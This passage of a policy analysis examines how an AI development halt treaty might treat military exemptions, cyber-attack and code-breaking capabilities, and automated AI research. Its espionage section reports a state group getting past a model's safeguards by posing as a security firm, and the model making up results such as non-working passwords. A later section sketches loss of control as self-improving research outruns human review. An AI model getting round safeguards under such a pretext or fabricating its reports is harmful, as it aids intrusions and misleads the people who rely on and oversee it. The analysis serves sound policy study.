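An exempt programme would soon grow, because a halt would leave thousands of engineers and many chips with less to do, and only the state could legally train frontier models. People in Washington have already studied moving frontier training into government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) examines the problems of a national effort to build AI far beyond human ability, and points out that American data centres rely on Chinese factories for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise. Moving training to a secret government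 site might therefore hide it more reliably from inspectors and the public than from Chinese intelligence.

An exemption for military programmes can also delay a halt that is meant to begin when a model passes a set threshold. If the parties test only commercial models, a military model could pass the threshold first without anyone outside the programme knowing. Companies would continue training, and the halt would begin only when a commercial model passed the same threshold.

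An exemption for military AI training would also weaken each government's incentive to take part, since both could keep the agreement and still race each other. Each would have stopped its companies and received almost nothing in return. The National Institute for Public Policy predicts that China would sign AI rules and ignore them, while American courts made American companies obey. With an exemption, China would not need to break the rules, because a Chinese laboratory could call its work military. Chinese officials could make the same objection about an American laboratory with a Pentagon contract.

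The effect of a military exemption depends on the purpose of the halt. If the halt is meant to prevent misuse by terrorists and other non-state actors, an exemption does little harm as long as armies keep their models secure. But if it is meant to prevent loss of control, letting armies train models defeats the purpose, because a system that escapes from an air force laboratory is as dangerous as one that escapes from a company.

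### A ministry rents the company's chips

Suppose a halt agreement bars companies from training any model with more than 10^25 operations, but includes the same exemption as the EU's for work done exclusively for defence. When the halt takes effect, a company stops a half-finished training run in a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips. Five days later, the defence ministry rents 50,000 of those chips, hires the engineers as contractors and copies the half-finished model.

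Suppose a company obeys the halt, but the defence ministry starts a new training run. Because the military exemption applies to any type of entity, it also covers the engineers. At about 10^15 operations a second for each chip, the ministry can add 3.8 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, about 18 times the compute used to train GPT-4. A rival's satellites show that the building uses as much electricity as it did before the halt, but if the rival asks why, the ministry replies that the work is secret.

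Securing a commercial site for classified work takes time, but this would slow the ministry less than one might expect, because a frontier model learns mostly from unclassified text and computer code. The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that spy agencies can already do some work on unclassified networks that use commercial data centres. The ministry could train the model in such a data centre and add classified data later at a more secure site.

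The company would also benefit, because its engineers would return knowing how to build the next model. If the ministry let them train smaller commercial models on the new model's answers, those models could improve a great deal without breaking the limit.

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the lease would make no difference, because the run would exceed the training limit no matter who ordered it. Plan A would let the other side's auditors in. A treaty that exempted some military work could still close this gap if it applied the training limit to the chips regardless of who leased them, made the building's owner responsible for every run, and barred companies from giving unfinished models to exempt bodies.

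### Exempting use but not training

The most promising compromise lets armed forces run any legal model on secret material but forbids them, like everyone else, to train a more capable one. Armies could keep their planning software, and intelligence agencies could use AI to sort intercepted communications. The compromise also avoids a dispute over how weapons may use AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that governments could check compliance with many AI agreements without speculative new technology, but that detailed rules on AI in weapons would face severe political difficulties.

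Before the agency brought any secret data into the military hall, inspectors could link groups of chips with cables fast enough to run a large model but too slow to train one, then seal the cables and leave. They would return from time to time to check the seals from outside the racks. As with Australia's welded reactors, the physical construction would partly make up for what inspectors cannot do. The arrangement becomes less reliable if researchers find ways to train over slow connections, which is one reason Scher and colleagues would ban research on such methods.

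Use and training are hardest to separate in automated AI research. A model that designs its successor is being used, so a facility exempted for use could run many such models and do research that the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues therefore want to halt development before such models exist. After that point, inspectors would have to check how people use models as well as whether anyone is training one, which requires more intrusive access. An exemption for use is much safer if the halt begins early.

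Spy agencies would still want to adjust models on their own data. To permit this, a treaty could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention and allow each country one small military site with a fixed number of chips. Inspectors would count the chips but not read the data. The table uses Scher and colleagues' computing speeds, which are faster than those in the earlier example of a shared data centre because they assume low-precision arithmetic.

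| H100 chips at the exempt site | Time for 10^24 operations | Time to repeat GPT-4's training |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 42 years |
| 100 | 117 days | 6.7 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 8 months |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 25 days |

A site with 100 chips could adjust existing models but would be poorly suited to building a new frontier model. A site with 10,000 would be a serious training centre. A defence ministry would push for the larger number and its rival for the smaller, and they would probably have to settle on a number in the hundreds.

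Any limit on the size of an exempt military site would also have to keep falling. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued during a halt, a site with 900 chips would have to shrink to 300 after one year and 100 after two to remain equally harmless. Armed forces might accept a small exempt site initially, but they would be much less willing to give up two-thirds of its remaining chips every year.

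## State conduct: cyber attack and code-breaking

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown flaws in software and build working attacks on them. No treaty required anyone to stop at that point, so governments' next actions are some evidence of how they choose to treat a capability that would probably trigger a halt under an agreement.

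A zero-day is a software flaw that the program's makers don't know about, so they have had no days to fix it. Anthropic reported that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Automated tools have searched for bugs for decades, but someone still had to turn each bug into an attack, which slowed attackers down. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* reports that Mythos could also write the attacks. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Mythos scored 83.1% on CyberGym, a benchmark that tests how well models exploit real software flaws, compared with 66.6% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

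Anthropic had a commercial reason to make Claude Mythos Preview sound formidable, so outside tests count for more. The UK government's AI Security Institute got early access and could compare Mythos directly with earlier models because it had run the same cyber tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood points out. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found that performance had continued to improve on isolated hacking puzzles and had improved significantly on simulations of a whole attack. Mythos solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles. It was also the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step break-in, which has no active defenders, and succeeded in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By mid-May a newer version had succeeded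 in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts, according to Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

In November 2025, the institute estimated that AI cyber ability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The gain from these two models may have been a single jump. But if negotiators took two years to agree on a cyber trigger, AI cyber ability would meanwhile grow eightfold at the November rate and about 34-fold at the February rate.

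A trigger based on a test score would also have to specify how much to spend on the test. The writer Drew Breunig observed that the institute got better results the more it spent on running the model (cited in Willison 2026). A cheap test could therefore miss an ability that an intelligence service with plenty of chips would find in the same model.

### Who got access to Mythos

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. It first gave the model to eleven partners so they could repair their systems before other developers had a similar model. According to Stanley's *The Zero-Day Machine*, they were the Linux Foundation, JPMorgan Chase and nine technology companies, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike. When Anthropic published its technical assessment, more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still open to attack. By early June, about 150 organisations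 had joined the scheme, Project Glasswing, and the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026).

All eleven launch partners are based in the United States. The scheme still partly protects China, because a Chinese bank that runs a common operating system can install the same repairs as an American one. But the bank cannot use Mythos to look for flaws in software that only Chinese companies run, and until the repairs arrive it is exposed to anyone who has the model.

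Withholding a model is a much smaller sacrifice than halting development. Anthropic kept improving Mythos while it restricted access, and the version that the British testers saw in May was better at cyber attack than the one Anthropic had judged in April to be too dangerous to sell. The decision to withhold Mythos was also made by a company, so the American government's conduct is a better guide to what states will give up.

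### The NSA's use of Mythos

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and helps to protect American ones. It had access to Anthropic's Mythos model almost immediately. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Engineers Deploy Inside NSA to Run Mythos Cyber AI* says Axios reported the agency's use of the model in April. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops* says the Financial Times later reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to adapt Mythos for offensive operations, and that the model could help the agency break into networks in China or Iran.

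These reports rely on unnamed sources. As TechSpot points out, they leave it unclear whether the engineers help with live operations, or whether the agency has used Mythos in any. There is fairly good evidence that the NSA has the model and wants to use it for cyber attacks, but no public evidence of what the agency has achieved with it.

The NSA apparently had to go against its parent, the Defense Department, to keep Mythos. The department had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and tried to cut it out of contracts because the company wanted to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance and autonomous drones. The NSA reportedly obtained an exemption. Jacob Krell, an executive at the security company Suzu Labs, told CPO Magazine that, if accurate, this suggests the intelligence agencies rate the model highly.

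The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic is the closest this episode comes to a government refusing a limit. But a supplier set that limit, and it bound only American forces. A treaty would impose the same limit on Chinese forces, so the department's response to China could differ from its response to Anthropic.

According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the NSA made this decision because America's adversaries would surely use such tools too. If that is the real reason, an agreement that bound China would weaken it. But the model would still be useful against Iran, which would probably not be a party to the agreement.

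### Chinese espionage with an American model

In November 2025, before Mythos, Anthropic reported that a group it believed, with high confidence, to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got round the model's safeguards by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making only a few decisions in each campaign. The group succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude hampered some of its work by making things up, such as reporting passwords that did not work.

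Anthropic's account is the main evidence for this. Some security researchers complained that it contained too little technical detail for outsiders to check, and the Chinese government routinely denies state hacking. If the account is right, Chinese intelligence was willing to hand most of an operation to AI while the technology was still unreliable, and to run it on the servers of an American company that could monitor it. An American halt would have left the group with that model but denied it a better one later.

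Chinese armed forces have also adapted models that they can run privately. Reuters reported in 2024 that researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army had built an intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Llama, which the American company Meta lets anyone download. In 2025 the security company Recorded Future concluded that the Chinese military had probably adapted both foreign and Chinese models for intelligence work. The evidence is mainly research papers and purchase notices, which are a better guide to the military's interest in these models than to its use of them.

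Much less is public about Beijing's response to Mythos than about Washington's use of it. Chinese officials had reason for alarm, since an American spy agency was reportedly adapting the model for use against networks such as theirs. But Chinese laboratories kept developing their own models, and the maker of Kimi K3 planned to let anyone download it. A government that saw such a model mainly as a secret weapon would be unlikely to let a company release it. Beijing may have thought Kimi K3's cyber attack capabilities were too weak to be worth restricting, or it may have cared more about spreading Chinese AI around the world.

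### Exploiting a flaw or repairing it

A government that learns of a zero-day can use it to spy or report it to the software's makers so they can fix it. It usually cannot do both for long, because the fix stops everyone from using the flaw, including the government.

In the United States, a board of officials from several agencies makes this choice under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017. The board weighs the intelligence a flaw would yield against how many people rely on the software and how likely others are to find the flaw. The NSA provides the secretariat. In China, rules that took effect in 2021 require companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within 48 hours. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, concluded in 2023 that the ministry passes reports to bodies linked to the Ministry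 of State Security, China's main civilian spy service. Chinese spies may therefore learn of a flaw before users can fix it.

Keeping software flaws secret can cause serious harm. The NSA reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling the company, which released a fix in March 2017. In April an unknown group published the NSA's tool for exploiting the flaw. In May a program called WannaCry used the tool to spread through computers without the fix, and disrupted British hospitals. The American and British governments blamed North Korea for the attack.

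A simple calculation shows how AI changes the choice. Suppose a secret flaw brings its holder intelligence worth v each month, and that each month there is a probability r that a rival finds the same flaw and does harm h with it. The secret lasts 1/r months on average, so keeping it pays if

v / r > h

Suppose v is 1 and h is 20. If a rival has a 2% chance of finding the flaw each month, the secret lasts 50 months on average and is worth keeping. If the rival acquires a model like Mythos and the chance rises to 10%, the average falls to ten months and it becomes better to repair the flaw. These numbers are invented, but the case for repairing any particular flaw gets stronger as more countries acquire such models.

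The case for giving up the model does not get stronger in the same way. An agency that reports a flaw loses one way into foreign networks, which matters little if it has a model that can find thousands of others. A halt would deny it better models and the growing supply of flaws they would find. So a government might report far more flaws for repair and still refuse a halt.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

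A weakness in cryptography is harder to repair than a software flaw. Secure websites, messaging services and banking apps depend on public-key cryptography, which lets two computers agree on a secret key even if someone is listening. It relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. One widely used version, elliptic curve cryptography, dates from the 1980s. Mathematicians have since designed replacements that should withstand future quantum computers able to solve the older problems, but moving the world's computers to these post-quantum methods takes years.

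Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026 that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics itself and do not affect the American post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public. According to Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, the New York Times reported that the weakness concerned elliptic curves, that Anthropic had known of it since at least October, and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November.

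A weakness in encryption can reduce the computation an attack needs without making the attack practical. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough compute.

The American government heard about the discovery first. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the relevant mathematics, in private talks that began in the summer. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. At least one technology company, Cloudflare, also got a briefing. Its head, Matthew Prince, said he could not share all the details,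 in a post reproduced in Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. These accounts mention no briefing for China.

On 2 December the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum methods. Its guidance listed encryption methods to find and remove, and suggested stronger versions of older ones as a stopgap, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). The NSA and two other agencies also said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The next day the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called the discovery new and valid. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and said it would remain "the domain of national security". The NCSC urged organisations to act, but kept its 2030 deadline for the most important systems.

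The public warnings also caused problems. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and by the end of the week an American official was assuring people they did not need to hoard food (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). Any government that had to announce a trigger would want time to prepare, and a rival might interpret the delay as concealment.

The American government has a reason to exploit the weakness as well as repair it, and in cryptography it can partly do both. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and American agencies presumably do the same. New encryption protects future messages but not those already copied, so a country that learned to exploit the weakness could keep reading its stock of old messages after everyone had moved to better methods. Nobody outside government knows whether the NSA has tried to do this.

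OpenAI apparently succeeded within about a month of Anthropic's discovery, or at least within a few months, which suggests that such a secret may not last. That interval is a rough guide to how soon China might find the same weakness. OpenAI had models about as good as Anthropic's and may have known that there was something to look for, which everyone knew after 5 December.

AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report in which researchers at universities in Finland and China credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to withstand future computers. This is some evidence of skill at checking cryptographic systems, but it is not evidence that a Chinese laboratory has found the American companies' weakness.

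### The reported pause in code-breaking research

VandeHei reported that the Trump administration asked the companies to pause this line of research. One fear among intelligence officials was that China might steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies complied. Reuters reported that all three had paused at the NSA's request, Anthropic since October and Google since November (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking*). On 8 December the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

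If the reports are right, a capability set off this small halt, which would show that the American government can get its leading companies to stop a valuable line of work within weeks, without a new law, once its intelligence officials are worried enough. VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, so the request may not have been an isolated case.

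The NSA was reportedly also considering more permanent restrictions. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) carried the Reuters report. According to Faisal, people doing sensitive code-breaking work at AI companies would need government security clearances, commercial users would be less able to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA would get a first look at important findings. These domestic limits would not restrict the agency's own code-breaking, so they fit the second of the three claims about military value, that states will accept a halt for companies while continuing their own programmes.

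Industry and independent experts told Geller (*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026) that controls on research would harm national security. Constantin (*NSA AI cryptography curbs*, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar point in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The companies have an interest in avoiding regulation, but the argument is sound as far as it goes, because a pause by one country does not protect anyone from a discovery made in another.

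A pause that also bound China would meet that objection, but inspectors would struggle to verify compliance. A data centre using a model to look for weaknesses in cryptography may look much like one using it for any other mathematics. A treaty could more easily stop both countries from training models that are better at mathematics than today's, but they would then give up far more than a few code-breaking projects.

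### What a rival would have to learn

A shared trigger works only if the country that reaches it tells the other. In the cryptography case, Anthropic is said to have known of the weakness about two months before the NSA's public warning, if not earlier. The companies are still withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. If a halt had depended on prompt notice to China, the United States would have been late.

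But American practice in 2026 was less secretive about some things than about others.

| What the leading country discloses | What its rival gains | American and British practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| That a model has found a serious weakness | A hint that the weakness exists and is worth looking for | Announced after about two months |
| Scores on simulated attacks | An idea of how good the model is | Published for Mythos |
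| Flaws that developers have repaired | Little, except against people who have not installed the repairs | Published for a small share of the flaws Mythos found |
| Unrepaired flaws, or the methods used | A weapon, or the means to make one | Withheld |

A halt trigger based on scores from simulated networks would require little more than what the UK institute has already published, and the scores would not reveal any real target. A trigger that required proof from real findings would force states to disclose flaws that could be used in attacks, and no intelligence service would agree to that. A laboratory could still prove later that it had known of a flaw by publishing a digital fingerprint of the finding on the day it was made. After the flaw was repaired, the laboratory could release the full text for anyone to check against the fingerprint.

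A test score measures the ability of the model the testers were given. The NSA has reportedly had its own copy of Mythos adapted, and that version may be better at cyber attack than any model the British institute has tested.

### Whether shared exposure favours a limit

The best argument that cyber attack could still work as a trigger is about defence. American and Chinese networks run much of the same software, so a model that can break into one can break into the other. This favours the United States while it alone has the model. Once both countries have it, each can attack the other's banks and power stations, and the country with more of its economy online has more to lose. Both would then gain from repairing flaws quickly and from keeping the best models away from criminals.

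The NSA's advice in December gives this argument some support. Part of the agency's job is to read other people's messages, yet it urged a faster move to encryption that it would find harder to break. Protecting American secrets evidently mattered more to it than some future access to foreign ones. However, the advice was aimed mainly at America's own classified and military networks, and withholding the method preserved the chance to exploit anyone who was slow to switch.

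Even if rivals had equally good spying tools, the tools would be just as useful against third countries, and the rivals might not stay equal. Breunig thinks defenders now have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If so, the United States, which has more chips, can search longer for flaws in both attack and defense.

The events of 2026 show that both governments value AI for cyber attack, but not that they would refuse to limit it, because nobody offered either of them a mutual limit. Their actions are consistent with wanting to keep the ability under any terms, but also with not wanting to be the only one without it.

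A halt would give defenders time to catch up. Mythos reached these results as a general-purpose model, and each better model is likely to expose flaws that the last one missed, so the people repairing software have to start again. If training stopped, they could work through the flaws that existing models can find and gradually fix most of them. These repairs would protect ordinary computer users, but they would also leave the NSA and its Chinese counterparts with fewer flaws to exploit each year the halt lasted.

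## State conduct: automated research

Automated research may be the hardest trigger capability for a state to give up. A model that can do research could improve almost every weapon the state has and help build its own successor, whereas a model that finds software flaws makes the state better at only one kind of attack.

Some of this research is AI for science, in which models help people make discoveries in physics, chemistry or biology, and the rest is automated AI research. A halt would affect both. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) observe that models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and other tasks at the same time. If companies stopped building better models, scientists could keep using the ones they had but would lose the gains they expected from later ones.

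A halt would deprive defence ministries of a research tool they barely pay for. The US Defense Department planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Private investment in American AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest data-centre companies were spending several times that in 2025. Pruet and colleagues conclude that governments will get a tool for speeding up science from a civilian effort about as large as their own defence research.

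### Submarines built to serve into the 2080s

A submarine carrying nuclear missiles deters attack because an enemy cannot find it. The United States plans to build twelve submarines of the new Columbia class. Pruet and colleagues ask what would happen if AI made undersea sensing technology advance ten times faster starting in 2030.

1. At the ordinary pace, the sensors of 2040 would be ten years better than those of 2030.
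2. At ten times the pace they would be a hundred years better, a level that planners would otherwise have expected in 2130.
3. The last Columbia submarines should retire in the 2080s. By 2040, before the twelfth has made its first deployment, sensing would be some fifty years beyond anything its designers expected it to face.

The sensors that planners expected in 2080 would arrive in 2035. The navy could not respond by ordering a new class of submarine, which takes decades to design and build.

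If only one country had such submarine sensors, it might threaten its rival's ability to retaliate. If both had them, each would lose the safest part of its nuclear force, so both might prefer that nobody made the discovery. But they could not prevent it just by banning research on submarine detection. Superconductors, which carry current without resistance, can pick up a metal hull's faint magnetic trace, and one that worked at higher temperatures would be easier to use at sea. Scientists already use AI to look for such materials, which would have many peaceful uses, though nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues add that a rival may find it almost impossible to detect a discovery made inside a data centre.

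The tenfold rate is an assumption rather than a forecast, and it covers only the growth of knowledge. A state would still have to test the sensors at sea, manufacture them and deploy them across an ocean, while engineers on the other side used AI to make submarines harder to find. Experts also disagree about whether AI will speed up science, and by how much. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25, which is also a tenfold rate. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down, because researchers may hold on to a wrong theory if a model based on it predicts well.

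### What METR found at Anthropic

The best measurement of automated research comes from AI research itself. From August to October 2026, staff from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

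METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measure was the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index, which had risen in one year by roughly as much as it used to rise in two. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, but researchers described "signs of life".

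A doubling of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' speed, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

Models improve because companies use more compute and because researchers find better methods. Suppose each used to supply half the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the total to double:

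0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, labour and experiments matter equally, so tripling the output of new methods without more experiments takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easy discoveries sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

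The same model shows that the submarine example is far from anything METR measured. If sea trials could not expand, making progress in sensing ten times as fast would take a hundred times the labour. AI research is also unusually easy to automate, since most of the experiments run on computers.

### How a rival could check the pace of research

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's account. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated purpose was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

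A treaty inspector from a rival state would look for much the same evidence. Coe and Vaynman's theory of arms control focuses on what inspectors learn besides whether a state is complying. Here they might learn how to double the pace of their own country's research, so an inspection meant to slow the race could speed it up.

Even the inspectors might disagree about whether the condition for a halt had been met. For example, a treaty might order a halt once AI progress reached twice its earlier pace. The table applies that rule to METR's results.

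| Measure | Pace compared with before | Would the halt begin? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 | Just short |
| The same, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 | Uncertain |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 | Depends on the method |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | No |

A government that wanted to keep training could defend a figure of 1.4, while one that wanted its rival to stop could defend 2.8. If the treaty also required AI to be the cause, as Anthropic's safety policy does, the dispute would depend on an 80% figure that METR calls substantially uncertain.

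Anthropic has already had a small dispute of this kind. In August it told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, though still less than twice as fast. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic conceded in a private version that the true figure might be above two. METR calculated from one of its indicators that the figure was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and Cotra thought METR's findings showed that it already had. The threshold covers progress the company expects as well as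 progress it observes. A treaty could copy that wording to make the trigger fire earlier, but governments would then argue about forecasts.

Outside observation would not settle the matter either. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could still argue that the company's rate of progress had not changed. The acceleration became clear once METR added models that Anthropic had kept for its own use.

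A trusted body could work within this secrecy by examining all the evidence and publishing only a verdict. METR did something close to this, since it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. But Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and making models more capable, and a treaty inspectorate could not let the party it inspects drop a check. China is also unlikely to accept a verdict from a Californian non-profit, and the United States is unlikely to accept one from a Chinese institute. A joint team would show Chinese inspectors the evidence that Anthropic hid from its competitors. A cruder measure would be easier to check, such as the amount of computing power used for AI research, which some draft agreements propose to limit.

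### American policy

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to build AI for science at the Department of Energy, whose laboratories also design America's nuclear weapons. In his order, he compared its urgency to that of the Manhattan Project and directed the department to train models on federal scientific data and to look at laboratories where AI could direct robotic experiments. Pat Fitch, the deputy director of Los Alamos, one of the weapons laboratories, told Pruet and colleagues that "the most important thing is to get there first". Fitch's examples were fusion power and a $500 electric car, so economic power was at least part of the attraction.

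Three US administrations in a row have also tried to keep China from catching up by restricting sales of advanced chips or the machines that make them. In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the United States should go further. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) urged the country to keep as large a lead as possible, both in AI and in the scientific and manufacturing work that AI could transform. He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones and that companies made perhaps a hundred times as many of them. Chhabra spoke for a company that would gain from such controls, so his testimony is better evidence of what senators were hearing than of government policy.

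Chhabra also gave a reason to think China could gain more than the United States from faster research. China's industrial base is more than twice the size of America's and its shipbuilding capacity is over 200 times as large, so it could build newly designed submarines or drones in larger numbers.

### Chinese policy and the draft export controls

China's science ministry and its main research-funding agency started a programme on AI for science in March 2023. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which promotes AI throughout the economy, puts science and technology first among its fields of action. In April 2025, Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies" in AI, in remarks that Chhabra quoted to the Senate. If Xi believes that, he has good reason to want AI that can do research.

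On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's export control list. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require permission for the other 26. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the banned group includes models trained on the most sensitive national data and AI agents that serve national defence. A ministry spokesperson said the list did not target any country. One Chinese professor told the newspaper that such updates help stop others from "cherry-picking" the country's most advanced technology.

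*跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026) lists the draft's numerical thresholds for advanced AI. A model's core technology needs an export licence if training took at least 10^26 operations, if the model has at least two trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), or if it ranks among the ten best in the world. The tests for agents include splitting a task into at least 20 steps and coordinating at least 60 agents at once, both abilities that an automated laboratory would need.

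These figures could help negotiators, because Beijing has now described in writing the AI it considers most sensitive. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, also used 10^26 operations as the threshold at which companies had to report a training run to the government. Both governments have therefore used the same threshold, though neither required anyone to stop training there.

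The Chinese controls apply only to technology going abroad. They do not limit what Chinese laboratories may build, and foreigners may still use Chinese models over the internet, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that a company has already published is exempt, including the open version of Kimi K3, despite its size. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that within a week of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration that lets them release models openly and license them abroad.

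Beijing objected more strongly to losing a company. Manus, which makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. According to Rong, Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks of the deal becoming public and banned the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Both governments are therefore willing to forgo trade to keep AI research from each other, but neither has limited its own research.

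### The case for keeping the lead

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) describes two futures. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying its models and leads China by 12 to 24 months. In the other, it does neither, and China stays close behind. Anthropic prefers the first because a government can put a new AI capability to military use in weeks, and because better models speed up work on chips, biotechnology and advanced materials. It also expects the lead to reinforce itself, because more compute allows more experiments, the experiments yield better methods, and the resulting models help build their successors.

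METR's figures show how quickly that could happen. Suppose the leading country starts six months ahead and improves at 1.9 times the old pace, while its rival continues at the old pace. After a year, the rival would need about 17 more months to reach the position the leader held then, which is within Anthropic's range. If the rival also sped up, to 1.4 times the old pace, it would need about nine months. On these figures, a halt would deprive the United States of a growing lead, and China would have strong reason to want one early.

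Anthropic also argues that a large lead would make AI safer, because companies with a competitor close behind will skip precautions and governments will hesitate to impose any. It thinks safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength. The argument depends on the leader using its extra months to slow down, and the paper does not specify how many of those months to give up. China would also have to cooperate on terms set by a country that is trying to keep it two years behind.

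### A process nobody supervises

The opposing argument is that neither country gains from research it cannot supervise. Pruet and colleagues find a version of this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which treats a state's loss of control of its own AI as an unacceptable threat to other states too. If a laboratory does ten days of work each day, its managers must review ten times as much, hand the reviewing to other models, or leave most of the work unread. Any fault they miss may pass into the next model, which then does more of the research. Past some point, the country that owns the laboratory would know little more than its rival about what the laboratory was building.

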